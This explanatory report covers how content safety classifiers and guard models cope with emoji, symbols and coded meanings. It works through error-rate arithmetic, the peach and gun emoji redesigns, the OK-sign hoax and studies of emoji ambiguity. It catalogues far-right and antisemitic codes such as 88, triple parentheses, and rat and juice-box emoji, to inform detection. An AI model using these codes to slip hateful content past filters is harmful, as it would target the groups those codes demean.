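# Can safety classifiers handle meaning carried by emoji, symbols and visual innuendo?

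## What emoji are and what safety classifiers do

Emoji are small picture characters that people type into messages. Safety classifiers are programs that label content as breaking or not breaking a rule. Social networks run them on posts, and AI companies run them on users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. A message can be hard to classify when an emoji carries a meaning that none of the words state. *EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2025), a test of how language models interpret emoji, gives the example "She just sent me a 🍑 last night". If the conversation has been about summer fruit, the emoji probably means a peach. In a flirtatious conversation, it stands for buttocks, and the sentence may well be about a sexual picture.

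The fruit is the emoji's literal sense, which is what the picture shows. The sexual reading is a coded sense, a second meaning that a community has attached to the sign, whether or not anyone intends to hide it. A classifier that receives only the sentence has to give it the same label both times, so if the rule forbids sexual content, the label will be wrong once. Better training would not help, because the input lacks the information that separates the two cases. The label can only reflect a guess about which sense is more common.

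### One number, many drawings

When someone sends a peach emoji, their phone normally sends a number rather than a picture. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all digital text, assigns each character such a number, called a code point, and a formal name. The peach is U+1F351, PEACH. The receiving device or app then draws its own picture, called the rendering, for that code point. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, does not control these drawings, and companies' versions can differ noticeably. *Unicode Emoji* (2026), the Consortium's technical specification for emoji, asks designers to keep at least a common core shape. Its example is the honey pot, whose code point stands for a picture of a pot of honey and not for an idea such as "sweet".

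An emoji's formal name never changes, but it does not settle what the emoji means. The Unicode Consortium's *Emoji and Pictographs*, a page of questions and answers, says that the standard encodes emoji mainly by general appearance, and that their meanings vary with language, culture and context and may change over time. Older symbols have changed meaning too. The @ sign marked prices on shop signs before email existed, and software still identifies it as the same character. The Consortium publishes keywords for the intended uses of each emoji, but for current meanings it refers readers to Emojipedia, an outside reference site. It never removes a code point and will not discuss removing emoji, on the grounds that most of them have several uses. A platform concerned about how people use the peach emoji therefore cannot rely on the standard to solve the problem.

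Some emoji consist of several characters. A thumbs-up with a medium skin tone is the basic thumbs-up character followed by one of five skin-tone modifiers. Others use an invisible joining character. A black flag joined to a skull and crossbones appears as a single pirate flag on devices that support the combination, and as two separate pictures on devices that do not. A classifier may therefore receive two, three or more code points for what looks like one sign on a screen. People also build signs out of ordinary punctuation, such as the winking face ;-), and these can acquire coded senses too.

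### Four kinds of safety classifier

The simplest kind of safety classifier is a list of banned terms. It checks whether a text contains any term on the list and ignores everything else. If the peach emoji is on the list, the filter flags every peach cobbler recipe that uses it. Otherwise, it passes every message containing the emoji unless another listed term matches.

A trained text classifier also takes text, but it returns a score, often between 0 and 1. Developers collect thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe, and adjust the model until its scores fit those labels. The classifier never receives the written policy that guided the labellers, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so it has to infer the line between safe and unsafe from the examples alone. The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit.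 It returns up to seven attributes for a text, including toxicity, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Perspective is being shut down and will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

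Guard models are safety classifiers built from language models, and their usual job is to stand between a chatbot and its users. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, set out the routine. The guard checks the user's prompt against a set of policies and either blocks it or forwards it to the chatbot. Once the chatbot has answered, the guard checks the prompt and answer together and again blocks or forwards. In their notation,

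y = G(S, x),

where S is the set of policies, x is the prompt alone or the prompt with its answer, and y is "safe" or "unsafe". The policies in S can be a short list of categories or several pages of rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy that the developer has written, together with the content, and returns a decision with its reasoning. A developer can therefore change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) even supplies ready-made policies to paste in.

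In principle this flexibility suits emoji, since a policy could spell out how to treat the peach emoji. But OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. For some subjects, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned to miss very little, and passes only what they flag to a slower reasoning model.

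The fourth kind of classifier takes images and text together, and it overlaps with the guard models. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, present a compact guard from the chip maker NVIDIA. Its input is a user's text with at most one image, plus the chatbot's answer and a custom policy if there are any. Its output is a safe or unsafe label for the user's input and another for the answer, with a list of violated categories on request. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small model of the same name that works by question and answer. The operator supplies a yes/no question, such as whether the content contains sexually explicit material, along with the text, the image or both. The model computes one number for "yes" and another for "no", z<sub>yes</sub> and z<sub>no</sub>, and turns them into a score:

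s = exp(z<sub>yes</sub>) / (exp(z<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(z<sub>no</sub>)).

A score above 0.5 counts as a yes. When the question concerns an image and its caption together, the training label is "unsafe" if either part is unsafe alone. This rule doesn't cover innuendo in which a harmless picture and a harmless caption become suggestive together.

### The categories that guard models use

Meta's Llama Guard is one of the best-known guard models, and the current version, Llama Guard 4, filters both text and images. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the fourteen categories that go into the model's prompt. They include violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, hate, self-harm and sexual content, as well as less obvious ones such as defamation and elections. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* explains that the list is largely based on a taxonomy by the industry group MLCommons.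 Nemotron's default list has twenty-four categories, including one called "Needs Caution". It separates sexual content from sexual content involving minors, and hate from harassment, threats and profanity.

Other current guards include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard and PolyGuard. Singh and colleagues note that the field has no common standard for harm categories, so every dataset and guard model uses its own. Neither Meta's list nor NVIDIA's has a category for coded expression, so a peach emoji used as sexual code has to be classified as "sexual" based on its meaning, just as a plain sentence would be.

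### Counting errors

A false positive is harmless content that a classifier flags. A false negative is harmful content that it misses. How the two relate is easiest to see with counts from a real platform. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the authors judged each post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 2.7% of the posts unsafe. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.5 with the full policy in its prompt, had results that correspond to roughly these counts:

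| | Harmful posts | Harmless posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 15 (false positives) | 33 |
| Not flagged | 9 (false negatives) | 958 | 967 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 18 of 33, or 55%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 18 of 27, or 67%. Researchers often combine the two as F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.60 here. On the same sample, everything that Bluesky's own moderation system flagged was harmful (100% precision), but it missed nearly nine in ten of the harmful posts (12% recall).

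*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eighteen guard models, also uses the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a classifier flags. In the table, that rate is 15 of 973, or about 1.5%. Even at this low rate, nearly half of the flags are wrong. Harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 36 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces about as many flags as the harmful posts do.

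The same arithmetic applies to a single emoji. Its base rate is the share of all items containing it that are harmful. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If a classifier kept the recall and false positive rate from the table, 98% of its flags would be correct for a sign that is harmful half the time, but only about 30% for a sign that is harmful one time in a hundred. The error rates would probably vary between signs too, but flags would still be less reliable for signs that are rarely harmful. Benchmark scores therefore need careful reading. In *TRACE*, where 57% of the prompts are unsafe, the best guard reaches an F1 of 0.91, but a similar score should not be expected on ordinary posts. On the Bluesky sample, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.14 for Llama Guard, against 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from,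 though Llama Guard was designed for chatbot conversations, not social media.

If a classifier returns a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. Raising it usually reduces false positives and increases false negatives. For example, according to the documentation of a Perspective plugin for the forum software Discourse, the standard toxicity model at the default threshold flags a friendly declaration of love because it contains a swear word, while a second model, for severe toxicity, lets it through.

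However, no threshold can separate the sexual uses of the bare peach sentence from the literal ones, because every copy gets the same score. Suppose seven in ten people who write it mean the coded sense, and a well-calibrated classifier therefore scores it 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 would flag every copy, three in ten of them wrongly, while a threshold of 0.8 would let every copy through, including the sexual ones.

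### Three questions behind one label

A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" on the peach message depends on whether the model has learned the coded sense, whether it can identify that this sense is meant here, and whether the content, read that way, breaks a rule. A mistake on any of these can produce the same wrong label, so a test that records only the label cannot show which mistake occurred.

A model that has never encountered the coded sense will treat the message as being about fruit and miss the sexual uses. More training examples, or a definition in the policy, might fix that. But a model that knows the sense may still apply it badly, reacting to the sign wherever it appears. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with words. Even the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which checks a chatbot's answer piece by piece as it appears, may base its judgment on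 isolated keywords rather than the whole context, according to the paper. A guard that treated the peach as such a keyword would flag the cobbler recipe. The fix for this is more context, such as the earlier messages in the conversation, and a model that uses it.

A model can understand a message and still misjudge whether it breaks a rule, because that depends on the policy. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a plainly worded request for how to download Netflix shows without paying, which a guard labels safe if its categories don't cover intellectual property. The wording of the policy also has a large effect. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to the bare names and definitions of Bluesky's labels, the same models flagged roughly half as many of the same posts. Even with identical instructions, two of the models often disagreed over whether a post was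 rude, one tending to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it.

Knowing that the peach message is sexual is not enough to decide whether to allow it. A dating service might allow it between adults, while a homework helper for children might not. If the person who sent the picture is a minor, the message falls under a different and far more serious category.

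## How emoji and symbols acquire sexual and coded meanings

The peach emoji stands for buttocks because it looks like them on most phones. Other signs acquired their coded meanings from old insults, puns, or groups that wanted a mark of membership. How a sign acquired its meaning affects how easily a classifier could learn it. A model that processes images might detect a resemblance, but a number code gives no hint of its meaning to anyone who hasn't seen it before.

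### Four routes to a coded sense

The best-known sexual emoji work by resemblance. The eggplant's shape suggests a penis and the peach's crease suggests buttocks. People also use resemblance to give emoji private meanings. In *Repurposing Emoji for Personalised Communication*, Wiseman and Gould surveyed people about emoji that had a special meaning for just them and the recipient. One respondent's friend wanted a picture of a person in a coffin, couldn't find one, and used the emoji of a person in a bath instead.

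The monkey emoji, by contrast, took its racist meaning from an insult that long predates emoji, the comparison of Black people to apes. The rat emoji is similarly used to insult Jews, which *CyberWell Policy Recommendations* (Cohen Montemayor, 2025) traces to Nazi propaganda that depicted Jews as vermin.

Other emoji meanings come from how words sound or are spelled. In *Emojis Decoded* (2024), a test of how well ChatGPT explains emoji, the goat stands for "Greatest Of All Time" because the initials spell "goat". The peach occasionally means impeachment, according to QuillBot's usage guide *🍑 Peach Emoji*. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a taxonomy of coded language in Chinese online reviews, includes a pair of hamburger emoji that stand for the sound of a word meaning "silly". Under its labelling rule, an emoji is coded only if its hidden meaning differs from what the picture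 shows. A chicken emoji in the name of a soy-sauce chicken dish is therefore not coded, but the same emoji at the start of a slang word for "crafty" is. Cohen Montemayor gives a hateful example, the juice box, which antisemites use because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

Some signs carry a message and also identify the writer to insiders as a member of their group. Neo-Nazis write 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, as Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe (2025) explain in *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*. Antisemites put triple parentheses around a name to mark the person as Jewish. Outsiders see only a number and odd punctuation.

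People can give an emoji a private meaning without wanting to hide anything, and most of the private codes described in Wiseman and Gould's survey were affectionate, funny or quick to type. Of the 134 people who completed the survey, 57 had no private emoji and 72 gave usable answers. When asked why they had picked a particular emoji, 19% said they wanted a picture of a word they already used, such as a pet name, and 17% referred to a shared story. Another 14% relied on how the emoji looked, 8% relied on wordplay, and 8% had started from an emoji typed or chosen at random. The most common reason for using an emoji at all was ease, at 28%, while only 6% wanted discretion to talk about sex or illegal activity. The researchers recruited through social media, so these shares may not hold for people in general, and anyone with something to hide had a reason not to answer.

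### How a joke becomes a convention

A single unusual use of an emoji means little to anyone who wasn't in the conversation. The use becomes a convention when people repeat it and expect others to understand. In Wiseman and Gould's survey, one respondent's private emoji had begun as a typo that "stuck".

The frog emoji went through a similar process in public. *Semantic Journeys* (2021) tracks emoji meanings from 2012 to 2018 by finding the words that people used most similarly to each emoji each year. In 2012 and 2013, the closest words to the frog were "lizard", "bunny" and "frog". That changed in 2014, and the paper connects the frog with two memes, one about minding one's own business and one about the cartoon character Pepe the Frog. By 2017, after the fad had passed, the emoji was drifting back towards its 2014 meme sense rather than the animal, and it had picked up another sense to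 do with gossip. Pepe himself became a mascot of the alt-right, a far-right online movement, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups.

Deniability gives people a reason to keep using a coded meaning even after it is widely known. According to the theory set out in *Emoji semantics/pragmatics* (Weissman, 2022), a speaker who implies something instead of stating it can deny having meant it. One of Wiseman and Gould's respondents was exchanging messages about sex with someone who was cheating on a partner, and thought emoji would make an accusation harder to prove.

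Outsiders learn the codes partly from insiders. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe found TikTok users explaining to others in a comment section how to use far-right codes correctly. Newspapers, reference sites and campaign groups explain the same signs to everyone else. These explanations make a sign less useful for secret communication, but they teach its coded meaning to people who would otherwise never have come across it.

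### The peach in 2016

In the autumn of 2016, the first test version of Apple's iOS 10.2 replaced the peach emoji with a rounder fruit that no longer looked like buttocks (MacRumors, 2016). Slate's *Apple's Peach Butt Emoji Is Now Just a Peach* (2016) suggested that people might keep using it for buttocks anyway. Many users protested. By November 15, the third test version had restored the crease, and Fitzpatrick (2016) wrote in *Apple Just Saved the Peach Emoji* that the new drawing arguably looked even more like a butt. Newshub's *The peach emoji is a bum again, fans rejoice* (2016) reported that the "rather phallic" eggplant was also safe.

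Apple had changed only its drawing of the peach, not the code point, but Wiseman and Gould write that users felt the change had taken away their second meaning. A respondent in their own survey had similarly used the triangular flag emoji in an online campaign only because it was red, although Unicode's description doesn't mention a color. A redraw in another color could make that use meaningless. It is not known whether the peach would have kept its second meaning without the resemblance, because Apple withdrew the new drawing before the public release.

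The dispute prompted the usual source for figures on the peach, Emojipedia's *How We Really Use The Peach*. On December 11, 2016, the site collected a random sample of English-language tweets containing the emoji over 12 hours. That produced 1,618 tweets, or 571 without retweets. Emojipedia then sorted a random 100 of the 571 by hand:

| Use of the peach | Share of the 100 tweets |
|---|---|
| Shorthand for buttocks, literal or figurative | 33% |
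| Sexual connotations or suggestive imagery | 27% |
| Fitness, usually squats | 13% |
| The fruit, mostly its flavor or color | 7% |
| Feeling "peachy" or generally positive | 4% |
| None of these, usually decoration | 16% |

Only one tweet in the hundred was about a physical peach, so the coded sense had become the normal one on Twitter. But many coded uses were innocent. The first row includes a complaint that final exams were about to kick the writer's 🍑, which no rule against sexual content would cover. If the sexual tweets are the 27% in the second row, a filter that flagged every peach as sexual would have been right about one time in four.

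These figures are rough. With only 100 tweets, a result of 7% is compatible with a true share of about 3% to 14%. The sample covers half of one Sunday, a month after a public argument about whether the peach looked like buttocks, which may have encouraged jokes about it. It also leaves out other languages and, as Emojipedia notes, private messages, where people may use the emoji differently. The sample is now ten years old, and later guides such as QuillBot's list the peach's meanings without counting them, so they can't show whether the proportions have changed.

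Refinery29's article *It's Official* mistakenly applied the percentages from the 100 tweets to all 571. It also reported that the peach's most common companion was the eggplant, and explained that both were equally suggestive. But Emojipedia attributed most of the fruit and vegetables that appeared alongside the peach to an automated account that advertised flowers with long strings of fruit emoji.

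### How a hoax gave the OK sign a second meaning

The "OK" hand sign, with the thumb and index finger touching, acquired a racist sense partly because people spread false claims that it already had one. It has signalled approval in Britain since at least the 17th century, according to *Okay Hand Gesture* by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organization that maintains a database of hate symbols. In February 2017 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan proposed flooding social media with the claim that the sign stood for white supremacy. ADL's *How the "OK" Symbol Became a Popular Trolling Gesture* (2017) describes how the hoaxers circulated a graphic that traced the letters W and P, for "white power", in the shape of the hand, and used fake email and Twitter accounts to bombard journalists and civil rights groups with the claim. The campaign died down after a few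 days, then took off in late April.

Because the claim had caused alarm, people on the right began posing with the sign to provoke those who believed it, and some white supremacists joined in. In a September 2018 update, the ADL still described the gesture as primarily a way of trolling the left. The ADL now says that at least some white supremacists were using it sincerely by 2019, citing the man arrested for the Christchurch mosque shootings, who made the gesture in court that March. The ADL added the sign to its database in September 2019 as one of 36 new entries, according to MPR News' *The 'OK' hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate* (2019).

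The SPLC gives a somewhat different history. It says Milo Yiannopoulos, a far-right commentator, used the sign in 2015, and that the 4chan campaign responded to a controversy over whether two visitors to the White House press room had flashed a "white power sign". On this account, the suspicion came before the hoax, whereas the ADL says the hoax created the racist reading. In both accounts, the hoaxers set out to spread the claim as widely as they could.

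In the 2020s, the ADL reports, the okay sign spread to an online subculture fascinated by mass killers. Some members posted it shortly before their own attacks, but most use it to gain status, and there it often loses its white supremacist connotations. The overwhelming majority of people who make the gesture still mean "okay", and the ADL notes that many have been falsely accused of racism for it. All this evidence concerns the hand gesture, mainly in photographs, and doesn't establish how often the 👌 emoji carries any of these meanings.

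Anyone who maintains a list of coded signs can therefore add one too early or too late. Listing the OK sign in 2017 would have helped the hoaxers, but leaving it out by 2019 would have meant missing a real use. 4chan users made similar claims about a polar bear emoji in the messaging app Kik. Mark Pitcavage, a researcher at the ADL, advised skepticism about any symbol announced as the big new hate symbol, since real ones typically take months or years to catch on.

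### Hateful codes on social media

Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe's work, published by the extremism research network VOX-Pol, is about far-right accounts on TikTok, but their case study covers only the comments under one video. The *Daily Mail* had posted Elon Musk's speech at events for President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, including a gesture that set off a wide public argument. By January 26 the video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. The researchers collected comments by hand and sorted them into praise for Musk, responses in other languages, "us versus them" messages, and far-right codes.

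Many of these codes are ordinary emoji that took their meaning from the video. A raised hand or a salute expressed support for Musk's gesture, and black, white and red squares stood for flags of Nazi Germany. Without the video and the surrounding comments, a moderator would have had little reason to suspect any of them. Other comments were hard to read innocently even without that context. One combined the number 88 with an allusion to the six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

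Some of the interpretations are less secure. The researchers tentatively suggest that the number 23 next to a DNA emoji could refer to the white race, because W is the 23rd letter. But the combination also has an obvious ordinary meaning, since humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. The researchers don't report how many comments they read or how many fell into each group, so the study shows that people used these codes but not how common they were.

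Worldcrunch reports that researchers Zibelnik and Ganslmeier found more than 1,800 German-language TikTok accounts promoting far-right codes in three days. *Visual Dogwhistles in Social Media Narratives* (Ganslmeier, 2026) describes an archive of over 50,000 videos and images, collected over five years from far-right accounts and related communities. It covers emoji, typefaces, editing styles, audio and body language. Because the researchers searched for far-right content, their totals can't give a base rate for any particular sign.

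The same caution applies to CyberWell, an advocacy group against online antisemitism. Cohen Montemayor wrote its submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, in cases that included the racist use of the monkey emoji. The submission sorts examples from Facebook and Instagram into animals, devils, stand-ins for the word "Jews", and older antisemitic stereotypes. CyberWell selected the posts to support its case for stronger enforcement and gives no counts of hateful or harmless uses.

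The examples are still informative because many of them rest on well-documented insults that are centuries old. The emoji used also differ between languages. The monkey emoji appears frequently in antisemitic posts in Arabic, where users draw on interpretations of a verse in the Quran, but rarely in English ones. English posts more often pair devil emoji with a phrase from the New Testament. In one case, a Jewish influencer posted a family photo for the Jewish New Year, and two users replied with a rat and a devil. The replies contained no words, and their meaning came from the person they targeted. CyberWell therefore recommends that Meta check emoji-only comments against the original post. For posts with text, it recommends flagging combinations of emoji and keywords.

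### Emoji maps from sex advertisements

Researchers have also used statistics to look for coded senses in advertisements for commercial sex. Wang, Laber and colleagues (2019), in *Sex Trafficking Detection with Ordinal Regression Neural Networks*, began with about 168,000 escort ads. They trained a model that represents every word and emoji as a vector, here a list of 128 numbers, also known as an embedding. For a word or emoji w and a possible neighbor c, the model computes

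σ(v<sub>w</sub> · u<sub>c</sub>), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

Here v<sub>w</sub> is the vector for w, and u<sub>c</sub> is a second vector, used for c when it is the neighbor. Training pushes the result towards 1 if c appears within five places of w in an ad, and towards 0 if c is a random word or emoji from the collection. Two emoji that often appear among the same words therefore end up with similar vectors. The model receives neither the pictures nor any information about what the advertisers meant.

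Wang and colleagues then flattened the vectors into a two-dimensional map. Hearts appeared near other hearts, flowers near flowers and phones near phones. The researchers took this as a sign that the training had worked. They also looked up two emoji that an anti-trafficking organization had listed as indicating an underage victim. Several other emoji lay close to these two, and the researchers wrote that they "perhaps should all be flags".

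The hearts and flowers suggest a less sinister explanation. If advertisers use similar decorations more or less interchangeably, those emoji will appear among the same words and end up close together on the map, whether or not they have a coded sense. The ads behind the map also had no labels, so it can't separate trafficking from other commercial sex. Another part of the study used 12,350 labelled ads, but the labels were experts' judgments of how likely each ad was to come from a trafficker, not confirmed cases, and only 82 ads received the highest rating.

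Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis*, used far more data, with 240 million ads from 2020 to 2025 and nearly 20 million distinct texts. They trained a model to predict hidden words and emoji, then mapped about 35 emoji that reports by the US Drug Enforcement Administration and the data company DarkOwl had linked to drugs, commercial sex or trafficking. Many of these emoji sat close together, and the researchers concluded that the clustering "validates" the reports.

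That conclusion is too strong. The map includes only emoji listed in the reports, so it can't show that they are unusually close to one another compared with other emoji. Freeman and colleagues did examine the 50 nearest neighbors of one listed emoji and found that some were on the list and others weren't. They suggest that the coded vocabulary may be larger than people believed, or may have changed. The unlisted neighbors could also be decorative.

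Closeness is weak evidence of meaning in ordinary language too. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but they appear in similar sentences about weather and coffee, so a model of this type tends to place them close together. Flattening 128 dimensions into a map also distorts some of the distances between points. An investigator could reasonably use such a map to find candidates, but confirming one would take independent evidence, such as case records or testimony, and a count of how often the emoji appears in ads with no connection to trafficking. Freeman and colleagues warn against conflating consensual sex work with trafficking, and they don't use their model to predict trafficking.

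### "Secret emoji" lists

Police agencies and campaign groups publish lists, some for parents, that pair emoji with hidden meanings. The best evidence for an entry is a report from someone with direct knowledge. Wang and colleagues note that compiling a trafficking list by hand is expensive and can require inside information from traffickers or their victims, and that traffickers regularly switch to new emoji. A good report can show that some people have used an emoji in a certain sense. To interpret a new message, a reader also needs to know how often people use the emoji in that sense, which a list doesn't show.

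Suppose that one in a thousand messages on a teenager's phone is about drugs, and that a listed emoji appears in 20% of those and in 2% of the rest. A message with the emoji is then ten times as likely to be about drugs as the average message, but 99 in 100 of the messages with it are about something else. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic because the list that Freeman and colleagues used includes hearts and common foods.

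Assuming that a symbol on a list always has its listed meaning ignores how often people use it in other ways. The ADL warns against this assumption in its database, giving the example of "100%", which some white supremacists use as shorthand for "100% white" and most other people use as an amount. People still make this mistake despite such warnings. After the OK hoax, a photo of the White House staffer Stephen Miller adjusting his suit and tie went viral with the claim that he was making a secret white-power sign. Others have mistaken the Circle Game, in which people trick each other into looking at a similar hand shape, for a racist gesture. Such mistakes do more harm when a platform acts on a list automatically.

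Lists also go out of date. On September 30, 2025, the ADL withdrew its Glossary of Extremism, which was separate from the symbol database. The glossary had over 1,000 entries, and the ADL said that an increasing number were outdated, Latin Times reported. Outdated entries may not have been the only reason. JTA's *ADL deletes glossary of extremism and hate amid flurry of right-wing criticism* (2025) reports that the decision came amid attacks on the ADL by Elon Musk and others, including complaints about an entry on the conservative group Turning Point USA.

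Some newer advice for parents drops the dictionary approach. The White Hatter's *Beyond Words* (2026), from a Canadian provider of online-safety education, advises parents to look at context and behavior and talk to their children rather than concentrate on memorizing a "secret emoji code". A parent who is unsure about a peach emoji can ask what it meant, but a moderation system usually has to decide from the message and whatever context it receives.

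## How meaning changes with the community and the screen

People sometimes disagree about an emoji because they interpret the same picture differently, and sometimes because their devices draw different pictures for the same code point. Companies can make their drawings more alike, but that doesn't help when people interpret the same drawing differently. A classifier that receives only text usually has no information about either kind of variation.

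### The pistol that became a toy

Apple tested a rounder peach emoji but never released it, whereas it did release a redesigned pistol. In August 2016, Apple announced that it would replace its black handgun with a green water gun that fall, according to MPR News' *Apple ditches pistol emoji in favor of water gun* (2016). The year before, authorities in Virginia had charged a 12-year-old over a post that contained the handgun emoji.

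Google kept its realistic pistol emoji (Kokalitcheva, *Here's Why Google Is Keeping Its 'Gun' Emoji Looking Like a Pistol*, 2016). Microsoft, unlike Apple, switched from a toy to a realistic gun, replacing the ray gun it had used since 2013 with a revolver in 2016 (Fortune, 2018). For more than a year and a half, a toy gun emoji sent from an iPhone could appear as a realistic gun on another company's device.

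The other large companies then changed their gun emoji in quick succession. WhatsApp, Samsung and Twitter had already adopted toy guns when Google began to switch in late April 2018, according to Emojipedia's *Google Updates Gun Emoji* (2018). Facebook and Microsoft followed within days, and all the major vendors had then committed to the redesign, according to Emojipedia's *All Major Vendors Commit to Gun Redesign*. Fortune connected the changes with mass shootings in the United States. Facebook explained that users might think they were sending a squirt gun when some recipients would see a firearm, according to ABC11's *Facebook, Microsoft and Google ditch handgun emoji for water gun*.

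The agreement lasted six years, until July 18, 2024, when X, formerly Twitter, began to show a firearm again on its website, according to iPhone in Canada's *X Reverts Water Pistol Emoji Back to Firearm Icon* (2024). Emojipedia's *X Redesigns Water Pistol Emoji Back To A Firearm* notes that no other major company did the same and that X redrew the gun again in August. X's iPhone app still showed the water pistol, according to AppleInsider's *X website reverts water pistol emoji to realistic gun*. The same post could therefore show a firearm on X's website and a water pistol in its iPhone app.

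Here is what each party would have had for an invented message, "See you after school 🔫":

| Situation | Sender's screen | Recipient's screen | Text classifier's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017, updated iPhone to Google phone | Water gun | Handgun | The words and U+1F52B |
| Early 2017, Google phone to updated iPhone | Handgun | Water gun | The words and U+1F52B |
| Sent between iPhones in 2015, reread in 2019 after updates | Handgun (when sent) | Water gun (when reread) | The words and U+1F52B |
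| Late July 2024, X's website to X's iPhone app | Firearm | Water gun | The words and U+1F52B |

The last column never changes because the drawing isn't part of the message, so a text classifier must give all four messages the same score. Yet the 2017 iPhone user may have been planning a water fight, while the person with the Google phone had some reason to be frightened. Even a moderation team that saw both drawings would have to decide whether its rule on threats depends on what the sender meant or on how the recipient could reasonably take the message.

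A redraw also affects messages that people have already sent. In a May 2018 post to a Unicode mailing list, *Major vendors changing U+1F52B PISTOL 🔫 depiction from firearm to squirt gun*, Voelker (2018) complained that readers might now interpret his old messages differently.

A platform could give its classifier some of the missing information, such as the sender's app and the date. Outside researchers have less information. Hillberg, Levonian and colleagues (2018), in *What I See is What You Don't Get*, found that Twitter's public data showed that a tweet came from an Android phone but not who made the phone, which matters because manufacturers draw their own emoji. Followers also read a public post on many different devices, so there is no single recipient's screen to report.

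### How much people disagree about one drawing

The best-known measurements come from Hannah Miller (later Hannah Miller Hillberg) and her colleagues at the University of Minnesota. In *"Blissfully happy" or "ready to fight"* (Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, 2016), 304 people in the United States rated emoji from −5 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). The researchers chose 25 popular emoji of faces and people, each as drawn by Apple, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and LG. Each participant rated a random 15 of these 125 drawings, shown without any text. The researchers later excluded three emoji because some images had been mislabeled, which left 110 drawings to analyze.

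To measure disagreement, the researchers took every pair of participants who had rated the same drawing and averaged the gap between their ratings:

D = average of |x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>| over all pairs i, j.

When two people rated the same drawing of an emoji, their ratings differed by 1.86 points on average, and in 25% of pairs they disagreed on whether the drawing was positive, neutral or negative. When they rated different companies' drawings of the same emoji, the average difference rose to 2.03 points.

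Different drawings of the same emoji added only about 9% to the disagreement that already existed over a single drawing, but the effect was much larger for some emoji. One participant described Apple's version of the "grinning face with smiling eyes", which had bared teeth and was later redrawn, as "ready to fight", while another called Google's version "blissfully happy". On average, ratings of Apple's drawing differed by more than 4.7 points from ratings of each of the other four drawings, which differed from one another by less than 2 points.

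Those figures describe drawings that are long out of date. When the team returned to the ten most ambiguous emoji in the fall of 2016, the five companies had updated 30 of the 50 drawings, 17 of them substantially. The broader finding has held up better, as a separate study by Tigwell and Flatla, cited by Hillberg and colleagues, found similarly wide variation with a two-dimensional measure of sentiment.

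Częstochowska, Gligorić and colleagues (2022), in *On the Context-Free Ambiguity of Emoji*, extended the question from feeling to meaning and covered far more signs. They asked 445 people in the United States to describe emoji "with a single, accurate word", and collected 30 descriptions for each of 1,289 emoji. Their score measures how far the answers lie from the most common answer:

variation = Σ<sub>v</sub> f<sub>v</sub> (1 − cos(e<sub>v</sub>, e<sub>m</sub>)).

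Here f<sub>v</sub> is the share of people who gave the word v, e<sub>v</sub> is that word's vector, and e<sub>m</sub> is the vector of the most common word. The cosine is close to 1 for words with similar vectors, so "hot" and "fire" count as near agreement. Sixteen emoji scored zero, meaning everyone gave the same word for each. The answers for 55 others were as scattered as words drawn at random.

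Food and drink, which includes fruit and vegetables, was among the categories with the most agreement. But asking for one accurate word encourages people to name what the picture shows. Someone who knows how flirtatious friends use 🍑 may still answer "peach". High agreement on this task is therefore good evidence of an emoji's literal sense but little evidence of any coded one.

### Whether surrounding text settles it

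Miller's team had expected much of the disagreement over emoji to disappear once people saw them in real messages. *Understanding Emoji Ambiguity in Context* (Miller, Kluver and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 2,482 participants in the United States and the ten emoji that had caused the most disagreement over sentiment. 235 people rated the emoji alone, and 2,247 rated them inside tweets. The study used 20 tweets per emoji and showed each tweet with the different companies' drawings of it.

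Text made little overall difference. Among people who saw the same drawing, text reduced the average gap from 2.24 to 1.76 for the raised hands but increased it from 1.63 to 1.94 for the "relieved face". The other eight emoji showed no statistically significant change, with some scores rising and others falling. Some participants blamed sarcasm. Others said the tweets were too short, and one gave the example of "I didn't expect to see her unexpectedly", which could be good or bad news.

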